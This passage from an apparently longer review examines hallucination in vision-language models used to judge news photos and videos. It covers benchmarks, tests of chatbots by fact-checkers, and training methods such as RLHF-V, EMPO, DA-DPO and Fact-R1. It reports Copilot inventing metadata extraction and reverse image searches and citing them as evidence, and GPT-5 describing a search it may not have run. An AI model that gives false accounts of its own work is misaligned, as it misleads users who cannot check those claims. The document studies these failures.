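In this calculation, a model that invents support for 20% of false captions catches 78% of them, and one that does so for 60% catches 54%. Persuasive captions might raise the rate of invention this much, because a caption that names a town or a rescue boat also suggests what to invent. A hallucination rate measured on ordinary pictures without captions could therefore be much too low for this calculation.

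The damage also depends on how much the verdict relies on the invented detail. If the model still caught 80% of false captions after inventing support for them, the two results would be 88% and 84%, and hallucination would hardly matter. Researchers can't estimate this effect just by comparing answers that contain an invention with answers that don't, because the captions that prompt inventions may be harder ones that the model would have missed anyway.

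Overall accuracy can hide the problem, because invented support pushes the model towards "authentic", which is the right verdict for a true caption. Suppose the model invents support for 60% of all captions. It accepts every true caption when it does this, and 90% of true captions when it reads the picture correctly, so it accepts 96% of true captions in total. If 95 in every 100 captions are true, its overall accuracy is about 94%, compared with 90% if it invented nothing, even though it accepts nearly half of the false captions.

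### What do studies of fake-news videos show?

Cui and colleagues built POVFNDB, a benchmark that separately tests the steps towards a verdict on a news video. It uses 3,624 short news videos from Douyin and Kuaishou. Perception tasks include finding the footage that matters for a verdict and naming the colour and position of text that the video's creator added. In the understanding tasks, the model identifies the video's topic and the kind of news it contains. In the reasoning task, the model gives a verdict and explains it.

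For each video, the researchers prepared a list of reasons that a good explanation should include. The rationale hit rate is the share of these reasons that the model mentions, as judged by GPT-4. The table gives results for six of the eight models, in percent.

| Model | Key footage found | Text colour correct | Rationale hit rate | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0 | 47.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
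| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6 | 39.2 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.4 | 44.6 | 33.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6 | 45.3 | 41.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9 | 28.3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.4 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 68.3 |

InternVL3-78B gave the right verdict on about three quarters of the videos but mentioned only a third of the expected reasons, so a model can often be right without a good explanation. The hit rate counts only how many of the expected reasons an explanation mentions, and doesn't penalize invented details. A model that mentioned every expected reason would score 100% even if it also described a street sign that wasn't in the video.

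Cui and colleagues found that models with higher rationale hit rates tended to be more accurate. Across the eight models, the rank correlation is about 0.74. Stronger models could be better at both, so this doesn't establish that better reasons lead to better verdicts. Gemini's hit rate may be inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference answers before OpenAI's o1 filtered them and human experts revised them. Gemini's hit rate is 10.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, but its accuracy is only 1.6 points higher.

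The results on text colour suggest how a perception error could affect the verdict. The models often cited presentation as a reason, treating yellow lettering as professional, for example, and red lettering as a sign of emotional manipulation. Cui and colleagues found that real and false videos in the dataset do differ in their use of red and yellow. But even the best model named the colour correctly less than half the time, so a model could apply a roughly valid rule to a colour it had misread. The rule is also a poor substitute for evidence, since anyone can choose yellow lettering for a false story.

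Identifying more of the relevant details did not reliably produce better verdicts either. When Cui and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to analyse the original footage, it got 73.9% of verdicts right and mentioned 33.2% of the expected entities, such as people and places. When they asked it to analyse the creator's text as well, it mentioned 40.1% of the entities, but its accuracy fell to 72.6%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model could not weigh the two kinds of evidence properly. However, the drop is too small to support a firm conclusion, and elsewhere the paper reports nearly identical accuracies for the two prompts, 70.4% and 70.3%.

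*From Form to Logic* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallucination that starts with mismatched text. A video's title says that a shop has many returning customers, while its on-screen text claims that a pregnant woman gave birth to seven boys and a girl on her way to hospital. A language model generated the explanation that the "shop" was a popular maternity clinic. The mismatch should have been treated as a sign that the post might be false, but the made-up explanation reconciled the two parts. Hallucination could plausibly keep a false post from being detected in this way, but this single example doesn't show how often mismatched titles have this effect.

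Their other example is a video whose title and pictures both suggest that an armed officer is overpowering a criminal. Police tape, a large crowd of bystanders and an odd remark on the soundtrack indicate that it is a drill. A detector that checks only whether the title fits the pictures would accept the video. It would have overlooked evidence rather than invented it, so this error is not a hallucination, although the two look the same in a table of verdicts.

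### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. Cui and colleagues give an example of a model's reasoning about the video that passes off an American freight train as one travelling from China to London. The model correctly points out the BNSF logo, but it also objects to the word "supposedly" in the creator's text. That word does not appear in the title or in the parts of the text that the paper reproduces, though it may have been in the parts the paper left out. If the model invented the word, a test that scored only verdicts would have missed the error, because the verdict was right.

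*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) separates two ways in which an explanation can be wrong, although for safety filters and not news detectors. These filters label posts as harmful or benign and explain why. The explanation may cite visual details that the picture doesn't support, or it may describe the picture correctly and give the wrong reason for the label. The researchers score the visual details with an average:

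$$\text{VES}(r, I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

Here $r$ is the explanation, $I$ is the image, and $s(e_i, I)$ is how well the image supports the detail $e_i$. Suppose an explanation of the flood post cites brown water, a red car, two people, a bakery and a street sign. If each real detail scores 1 and the sign scores 0, the average is a fairly good 0.8, even though the verdict may depend entirely on the sign. For news, it would be more useful to separately score the details that the verdict relies on.

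Benchmarks are especially likely to miss a model's bad reasons when the model can solve them from the text or the picture alone. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post which says that Adolf Hitler has come back to life. A model can reject it without looking at the picture, so misdescribing the picture would not lower its score. The paper also describes an image of an impossibly fat cat, which a model can reject without reading the text, and cites earlier work on COSMOS, another misinformation benchmark, where methods that used only the text could beat methods that used both.

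To find such items automatically, Lin and colleagues tried three measures. The simplest compares a detector's verdicts when it has the text, the image or both. A wrong verdict has a value $V$ of 0, a right verdict from one input has a value of 1, and a right verdict from both has a value of 2. The contribution of the text is:

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{text}) + V(\text{both}) - V(\text{image})\big]$$

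The formula for the image is the same, with the two inputs swapped. For the Hitler post, suppose the detector is right with the text alone and with both inputs, but wrong with the image alone. The text then contributes 1.5 and the image 0.5, so the measure classifies the item as biased towards text. If the detector is right only with both inputs, each contributes 1, and the measure classifies the item as balanced.

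But an item also counts as balanced if the detector gets it right from either input alone, because each input again contributes 1 even though the detector never has to compare them. A benchmark of "balanced" items could therefore include many that don't test whether the model relates the caption to the picture. The other two measures are based on how information flows through the model and on the effect of removing parts of the input. Lin and colleagues compared all three with human judgements on 300 items and concluded that reliable results require combining them. Even then, the results depended on which detector they used.

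A model can also judge most videos in FakeSV, the dataset that Cui and colleagues took their videos from, correctly from text alone. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of fake-news detectors, BERT, a small text model from 2018, got 78.4% of verdicts right after training on the text of other videos in the dataset. GPT-4o got the same score from the text and video frames without such training. Because text alone can produce this score, a similar score from a multimodal model is weak evidence that it understood the pictures, though GPT-4o may still have used the frames. All the untuned models in Cui and colleagues' test scored below 78.4%, although the two studies used different test videos.

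GPT-4o did much worse on FakeTT, a set of English-language TikTok videos, where it got 58.5% right. About 59% of the videos in the whole dataset are false, so calling every video false would probably work about as well.

Asking people to judge the explanations helps only if they can check the claims. *DiFaR* (2025) studies explanations that multimodal models write to assist other detectors. Experts compared 200 pairs of these explanations, using the article's text and image, and were instructed to consider factual accuracy, relevance and the range of perspectives. An expert could easily spot a mention of a street sign that isn't in the image, but a false statement about whether the town flooded this week would be harder to catch without looking it up.

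### Can hallucinations help to find false news?

*PHPFND*, a text-only system that Ma, Ma and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a model's hallucinations as a signal. GPT-4o first writes an analysis of a news article, and the system then checks whether the analysis conflicts with the article, with itself or with known facts. In one example, GPT-4o changes a person's name from Hill to Lucas while summarising.

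To find conflicts with the article, the system breaks each sentence into a subject, an action, an object, a time and a place, then compares the article's version with GPT-4o's. When it finds an error, it tells GPT-4o where the error is and what kind it is, and asks for a correction. It repeats this up to three times and counts how often each sentence in the article leads to a hallucination. A separate detector then reads the article and the corrected analysis. The weight it gives to sentence $i$ of the article is:

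$$\alpha_i \propto \exp\big(q \cdot f_i + \beta u_i\big)$$

The first term measures how relevant the sentence's content $f_i$ is to what the detector has learned to look for, $q$. The second adds weight according to the number of hallucinations the sentence led to, $u_i$. The detector learns $\beta$ during training. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a sentence that led to two hallucinations would get about 2.7 times the weight of an otherwise identical sentence that led to none.

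A true sentence can still be given extra weight. Ma and colleagues found that the passages that lead GPT-4o to hallucinate are largely the ones that are hardest for fake-news detectors, and a true sentence with several similar names could easily be one of them. The system beat other methods based on language models on a Chinese and an English dataset. But it also corrects GPT-4o's mistakes and uses outside evidence, so its success doesn't show that hallucination-prone passages are more often false.

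Some of that evidence comes from readers' comments, which the system uses along with Wikipedia to check GPT-4o's factual claims. Most commenters on the flood post may have believed the caption. If GPT-4o correctly wrote that the flood happened in another town, the comments could make that claim look like a hallucination, and the system might ask GPT-4o to change it.

### How well do chatbots check photographs and videos?

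Reporters and fact-checkers have also tested the chatbots that people use. These tests are closer to real life, but they are less controlled and don't separate hallucinations from other failures.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but got all three right only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

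One of the photographs, which resembles the flood example, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity identified it correctly from a number plate, the architecture and the muddy brown water, then searched for photographers who had covered the flood. It was the only one of the ten that Perplexity got entirely right. Grok identified many of the same clues, but it also read the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

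Grok did not hallucinate the shirt. It gave a real detail far too much weight. The other mistakes in the test also have different causes:

| Photograph | What the chatbot did | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flood in Valencia | Grok relied on the words on a shirt and chose Venice | Bad inference from a real detail |
| Earthquake in Myanmar | Copilot cited metadata and image searches that did not exist, and chose Moscow | Invented evidence |
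| Damaged kitchen in Morocco | o4-mini-high matched it to a similar kitchen in Ukraine | Failed search |
| Pope Leo XIV | Most chatbots named an earlier pope | Outdated or unbalanced training data |
| Destruction in Gaza | GPT-5 reported that a thorough search had found no published copy, and called the photograph AI-generated | Failed or invented search |

Copilot's answer is the clearest example of a hallucination leading to a wrong verdict. It claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none, run three reverse image searches and checked copyright records. It then cited these checks as confirmation of the wrong place, date and photographer. Because the made-up evidence was about the chatbot's own work, a reader could not detect the problem by looking at the photograph.

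GPT-5's answer about Gaza is harder to classify because it sometimes seemed to run real reverse image searches. It may have searched and missed the published photograph, or it may not have searched at all. Either way, it told the reader that a genuine news photograph was fake. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

CJR also reports that getting the location wrong often led a chatbot to get the date and the photographer wrong too. A single false observation can therefore produce several false statements that seem to support each other. If a model places the flood photograph in the wrong town, it may search for floods there, find a real one from this week and take the match as confirmation.

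All ten photographs were genuine, so the test doesn't measure how often chatbots accept false ones. The models are also more than a year old. A newer test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) includes many false posts and some newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists 39 major errors, mostly about images and videos.

One of those errors closely matches the flood post. Three versions of Gemini and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as footage of a May 2026 march by the same movement. Both the footage and the later march were real, so a plausible caption was enough to connect them. In other cases, chatbots identified AI-generated images as real. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all made this mistake with a picture that supposedly showed Earth from the Artemis II mission.

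Some chatbots rejected a false claim for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, posted with a false caption, as AI-generated. That answer would correctly warn readers that the post was misleading, but it would also tell them that a real fire never happened. In another case, Grok and ChatGPT accepted that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly identified it as an old video.

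Full Fact asked the chatbots about these claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Some errors continued after publication. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, still gave the wrong date for the march. By then, the chatbots could in principle have found the correct answer online, so a lack of published evidence can't explain these errors. The chatbots may not have searched, or may have searched but not recognised the video.

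OpenAI and Google objected to the test, partly because it used developer access to the models, older versions, and links to posts instead of image files. The last objection matters most for hallucination. If a model couldn't open the video behind a link, it had only the words of the post to go on, so its error is weak evidence about its vision. A model that described footage it had never received would still be hallucinating. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it counts the mistakes but not the total answers.

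Smaller investigations found similar mistakes in other products. AFP (2025) reported that Gemini and Copilot identified an image of a protest as genuine, although AFP's analysis found that Google's Gemini model had created it. Full Fact's *Fact check* found that Google Lens's AI summaries gave false information about widely shared images. In a later Full Fact test, a Google Lens summary linked a video of a confrontation on a train to a real stabbing on a train near Huntingdon, although the video was almost certainly AI-generated. Such an answer may be especially convincing because a reader who looks up the stabbing will find that it happened.

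### Do chatbots do better with text?

Chatbots seem to handle false claims in text considerably better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and one assuming it had. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

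On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the assumption. This is better than the experiments on false premises about images might suggest, but the two kinds of question are different. A chatbot can find an article reporting who shelled the monastery, but when asked about the logo on an imaginary cap, it has to notice that the cap isn't there.

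NPR counted an answer as a success only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a warning only in the sixth paragraph. The false attribution came from a video that impersonated the magazine, so Meta AI seems to have relied on a bad source rather than made it up.

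The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many answers counted as failures still included useful context.

Other tests of text answers are less encouraging. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, almost twice the rate a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. If the earlier error rate was about 18% of all questions, it was about 26% of the questions they answered. Answering every question could therefore account for roughly half of the increase, even if the chatbots were just as accurate as before when they answered.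 NewsGuard blames the rest on unreliable websites that the chatbots found through search. In August 2026, NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

A study by 22 public broadcasters, reported by DW, found significant problems in 45% of the answers that four AI assistants gave about the news. Major factual errors appeared in 20% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%, so the 45% covers more than hallucination. NPR mentions a similar distinction in research on Google's AI summaries, where about one in nine factual claims lacked support in the sources cited. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation.

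### Is it a hallucination or a failed search?

Outdated knowledge can produce the same false answer as a hallucination. Full Fact found that Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, an answer that was correct until he took office. In a separate project, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 text questions every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, none repeated the central false claim in the more sensitive questions about civic life, but some gave old policies or figures as current. A search would probably have corrected many of these answers, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* describes chatbots that did not use their search function on simple questions about current events.

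Finding good evidence seems to be a large part of the problem in fact-checking text. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models rated claims using only what they had learned in training. They scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each category of verdict equally. Reasoning and web search were not enough to make them perform well, but carefully selected evidence helped. If the main problem were that models invent things regardless of the evidence, better evidence should have made less difference.

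The same method could separate the two problems in images. A tester could give the model the flood post and an older copy of the photograph from a reliable newspaper, with the original date and town. If the model now rejects the caption, it probably lacked the evidence before. If its answer is still that a street sign confirms the caption, better search will not fix the error. The tester should also try a correctly captioned photograph taken this week and an older picture of a different flood in the same town. A model that rejects this caption too may have learned only that an older picture means a false post.

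## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Preference training can also reduce hallucination if the preferred answers are the ones the picture supports. In two recent experiments, it cut the share of image descriptions that mention an invented object from about half to less than a tenth. However, the trained models can leave out more of what is in the picture and do worse on other visual tasks. Systems built to judge news reach better verdicts after special training, but there is much less evidence that they give better reasons.

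### Correcting the wrong words

An ordinary rating records which of two answers a person preferred, but not which words were wrong. In *RLHF-V*, an early alternative, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the mistakes. If a model described the flood photograph as showing a blue car and two people wading past a bakery, an annotator would change "blue" to "red" and leave the rest alone. The original then serves as the rejected answer and the corrected version as the preferred one.

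The two answers are nearly identical, which leaves less room for shortcuts based on length or style. Li, Wen and colleagues' text-only reward model could still usually pick the corrected answer, so some shortcuts remain.

The dataset has about 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. On average, an answer has 64 words and between two and three corrected passages. Plain DPO gives every token the same weight, so a few corrected words count for little in a long answer. RLHF-V gives them more weight when it scores an answer:

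$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the input and the earlier tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. Dividing by $N$, the total weight, keeps long answers from scoring higher just for their length. If 5 of 60 tokens are corrections, their share of the weight rises from 8% to 31%.

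Before this stage, the researchers also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, with answers written by people. To separate the effects of these steps, the table gives the percentage of answers that human annotators judged to contain a hallucination.

| Errors counted | Muffin | VQAv2 only | Corrections, plain DPO | Corrections, extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
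| All types | 74.7 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |

RLHF-V's best-known result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, covers only errors about objects. The reduction across all types of error is about 26%, and half of that came from VQAv2, but the corrections seem to account for the whole improvement on objects. The extra weight made a difference of only two percentage points, or about three of the 146 answers in this test.

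Yu and colleagues also stopped randomly cropping the training images, because a crop can remove an object that the answer mentions. When they restored random cropping, the overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 59.6%.

The corrections used annotators' time efficiently. After training on only 200 of them, Muffin hallucinated about as often as it did after training on roughly ten times as many human rankings from Fact-RLHF. But the corrections had an advantage because they covered Muffin's own mistakes. When the researchers applied the same data and method to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

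Muffin's score also fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed descriptions and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, although its score for conversation rose.

Another test measured how often models invent objects that usually belong in a scene, such as a person on a street. Across four kinds of scene, models invented common objects more often in scenes where those objects usually appear, by an average of 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 5.0 points for GPT-4V. On streets, though, the increase was 2.3 points for RLHF-V and only 0.4 for GPT-4V, so the claim that RLHF-V resists this error better doesn't hold for every scene.

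### Making the objects matter more

Most of the newer methods get their preference data from other models or automatic edits, so their results support rewarding grounded answers but don't test what happens when people choose the answers they like.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, built their comparisons around the objects in each picture. Their method, EMPO, sums three DPO losses. The first keeps the answer the same and changes the image, as mDPO does, but it uses an image generator to remove or replace objects, whereas mDPO crops the image. The second changes the objects in the user's instruction, and the third compares two answers in the usual way. EMPO also gives extra weight to the words that name the key objects.

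For the flood photograph, the altered image might have no red car. A description that mentions the car should then become less likely.

Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two datasets. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with an invented object.

| Training data | Before training | Plain DPO | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 52.3 | 48.9 | 38.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 52.3 | 19.1 | 7.2 |

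The training data mattered even more than the loss function. Plain DPO on RLAIF-V did much better than EMPO on POVID. The answers in RLAIF-V came from LLaVA-1.5 itself, and a stronger model compared them, so the training addressed mistakes that LLaVA made.

EMPO reduces hallucination by about 63% compared with DPO, according to the paper's table. The introduction gives this reduction as 85.9%, but the table supports a figure near 86% only against a model without preference training. Removing the image comparison from EMPO raised its hallucination rate from 7.2% to 10.8%, while removing the extra weight on key words raised it only to 7.5%.

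EMPO lowered the model's score on the perception part of MME, a general benchmark, by 7.1%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. Wu and colleagues call the drop slight, but worse perception is an awkward result for a method meant to increase the model's attention to pictures.

### Spending less effort on easy pairs

Some preference pairs are so easy that a model learns little from them. If one answer describes a flooded street and the other a sunny beach, a model can learn to tell them apart without noticing small details. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found that training with plain DPO raised the scores of easy pairs much more than those of hard ones. They argue that overfitting to easy pairs also damages the model's general ability.

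To estimate how easy a pair is, they use two existing models. CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, compares the two answers' match scores. LLaVA-1.5 compares how probable it finds each answer given the picture. DA-DPO converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, averages them with weights that reflect each model's reliability, and adds 1. The result, $\hat{\beta}$, multiplies the usual DPO margin $m$:

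$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat{\beta}\, m)$$

An easy pair has a $\hat{\beta}$ near 2 and a hard pair has one near 1. Easy pairs have more influence on training at first but lose it sooner, so the effect is not simply a lower weight for easy pairs. The training signal is proportional to $\hat{\beta}\,\sigma(-\hat{\beta} m)$. When training starts, $m$ is zero, so the signal from the easy pair is twice as strong. Once $m$ reaches 2 for both pairs, the signal is about 0.04 for the easy pair and 0.12 for the hard one.

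The next table shows results for two models after training on BPO, a set of 180,000 automatically generated pairs. Lower is better in the two hallucination columns. Coverage is the percentage of objects in a picture that the model mentions, and GQA tests reasoning about images.

| Model and training | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
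| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before | 70.4 | 74.8 | 41.3 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 59.2 |

DA-DPO avoided most of the loss on GQA seen with plain DPO. For LLaVA-1.5, part of the gap between the two methods could have other causes, because the plain DPO figures come from a model that another team trained and released. LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned more objects after training, so it did not reduce its errors just by writing less. LLaVA-OneVision left out more objects, and its coverage fell by almost 11 points.

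When Qiu and colleagues trained on one quarter of the preference pairs at a time, the hardest quarter did not reduce hallucination the most overall. They suggest that some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, with a "rejected" answer that is actually correct.

They also trained LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 human ratings from Fact-RLHF, a more direct test of the role of human preference. Plain DPO increased hallucination on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 58.3% but reduced it on AMBER from 36.4% to 33.7%. DA-DPO reduced the rates to 48.0% and 27.6%, respectively. The same human ratings can therefore reduce or increase measured hallucination, depending on the benchmark and the training method.

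### Weighting the worst errors

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents HD-DPO, a method that gives more weight to severe hallucinations. HD-DPO first selects pictures that are likely to cause hallucinations. It adds visual noise to each picture and measures how much the model's description gets worse, both in how well it fits the image and in how predictable its wording is. This reduced a set of 23,000 images to 5,000.

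GPT-4V then finds and corrects the errors in the model's descriptions. To measure severity, the researchers show the model one of its false sentences and ask whether it contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model identifies the error, 1 if it does so only after it is given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. The score rises if the sentence contains several types of error, and it rises by a fifth if the sentence gets an object wrong.

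Suppose the model claims that there is a rescue boat in the flood photograph and won't accept that there isn't one. That sentence scores 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. If it also gives the wrong colour for the car but recognises the mistake at once, that sentence scores 0.5. With sentences of equal length, the description's severity $s$ is the average, 1.15. The loss uses it to multiply the part that comes from the rejected answer:

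$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid I,q)} - s\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid I,q)}\right)$$

HD-DPO also uses $s$ to strengthen the model's internal representation of the relevant parts of the image during training.

This kind of severity measures how persistent a model's error is, which may have little to do with how much the error matters to a reader. An imaginary street sign could get the same score as an imaginary umbrella, even though only the sign could decide the verdict on the flood post.

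HD-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 47.3% to 4.1%. Plain DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen images reduced it to 6.1%, so HD-DPO's image selection and severity weighting account for only two of the 43 percentage points. They made a larger difference on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 58% before training, 51% after plain DPO and 41% after HD-DPO.

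The score on MMBench, a general benchmark, rose slightly from 63.3 to 64.0. However, Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the objects in the pictures the model still mentions, and shorter descriptions have fewer chances to be wrong. If each detail has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a description with five details has a 41% chance of containing at least one invention, compared with 19% for a description with two. The share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 24.3% to 2.8%, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. But a model could lower that share by naming only the most obvious objects.

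### Can training teach a model to judge news?

A model that describes pictures better may still judge news badly, so some researchers train models directly on news verdicts. In *FACT-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the FakeVV dataset from about 100,000 videos published by the BBC, the *Guardian*, CNN and the *New York Times*. To create false items, they had GPT-4o replace a person, place, event or organisation in a video's title with one from a similar story. Like the flood post, these items pair genuine footage with a false account of it.

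They trained Fact-R1, which is based on Qwen2.5-VL, in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 85,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from titles, captions and audio transcripts, without seeing the videos. The researchers kept only the ones that reached the right verdict and identified the false detail.
2. DPO on 5,000 pairs with human preference labels. These target wrong answers, hallucinated descriptions of the false detail and violations of common sense.
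3. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 15,000 new examples, along with 5,000 exercises in captioning videos and reading text in news images.

The reward in the last stage depends on whether the item is true or false:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.8\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{words}} & \text{if true} \\ 0.7\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{words}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{entity}} & \text{if false} \end{cases}$$

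$R_{\text{words}}$ rewards words such as "First" and "However", which are supposed to indicate careful reasoning. $R_{\text{entity}}$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the reasoning names the false detail.

For a true item, this reward does not depend on the evidence the model cites. A model could call a correctly captioned photograph authentic, cite an imaginary street sign and still earn the full reward. For a false item, naming the false detail adds only 0.1, but this can have a large effect because GRPO compares answers with each other. If all five answers to a question give the right verdict and only one names the false detail, that answer earns 1.0 and the others earn 0.9, which gives advantages of 2.0 and −0.5. If some of the answers get the verdict wrong, the advantages depend mostly on the verdict.

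The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on FakeVV and two other collections of short videos.

| Model | FakeSV | FakeTT | FakeVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-R1 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| FakingRecipe, a specialised detector | 69.5 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| BERT, text only | 65.4 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.6 | 54.9 | 52.9 |

GPT-4o and the original Qwen model had no training on these datasets, so the fairest comparison is with FakingRecipe, although the paper gives two different accounts of which datasets the specialised detectors trained on. BERT scored 78.4% on FakeSV in Wang and colleagues' comparison, much higher than its score here and also higher than Fact-R1's. The two studies chose their test videos differently, and Zhang and colleagues translated the titles into English.

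Removing the training stage that used human preference pairs lowered accuracy only slightly on FakeVV, from 81.2% to 80.4%, and more on FakeTT, from 74.4% to 72.1%. Removing the reward for naming the false detail lowered FakeVV accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing the reward for words like "However" lowered it by 2.6. The wording reward may have encouraged longer reasoning, but it would be strange to treat such wording as a sign of better evidence.

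Zhang and colleagues tested Fact-R1's reasoning too, by asking GPT-4o-mini whether that reasoning identified the false detail. They report that it consistently did. But they scored only the false items that Fact-R1 had already labelled correctly, so the test misses any support Fact-R1 invented for true items or for false items it accepted. They also did not compare the reasoning with and without the human preference stage, so it isn't clear whether the 5,000 preference pairs reduced hallucinated explanations.

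Fact-R1 was trained on FakeVV videos from before 2025 and tested on videos from January and February 2025, so memorising the training stories is less useful. But the same editing process produced the false titles in both sets, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle a new kind of deception.

### Can simulated readers make a model less biased?

In *Thinking as Society*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the judgements of simulated social media users. Each user is a copy of a multimodal model with a profile that includes an age, country, profession and personality type. Twenty of them judge each post. Other models then merge the good explanations into a preferred answer and the bad ones into a rejected answer.

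The training gives more weight to posts that many simulated users misjudge. As a supplement to *Thinking as Society* explains, each post gets a score:

$$sc = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(c + \frac{p}{N - c}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $c$ the number who are right and $p$ the number who are partly right. If 5 of 20 users judge the flood post correctly and 3 are partly right, the score is 1 − (5 + 0.2)/20 = 0.74. An outside summary of *Thinking as Society* gives the loss as:

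$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,(1 + \omega\, sc)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, and the last, the preference term, trains it to favour that answer over the rejected one. With the researchers' settings, $\lambda = 0.16$ and $\omega = 0.35$, the weight on the preference term ranges from 0.16 for a post that everyone judges correctly to 0.216, or 35% more, for one that everyone misjudges.

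The known label determines which verdict is right, so this design does not reward popular opinion. If most simulated users believe the flood caption, the post counts as difficult and gets more weight. But the design could reward bad reasons. A user might correctly call the flood post false but give as the reason that it came from an unofficial account. That reason could end up in the preferred answer, and the model would learn to distrust unofficial accounts. The outside summary also describes giving users the true verdict and asking them to improve their explanations, which could encourage them to invent evidence for it.

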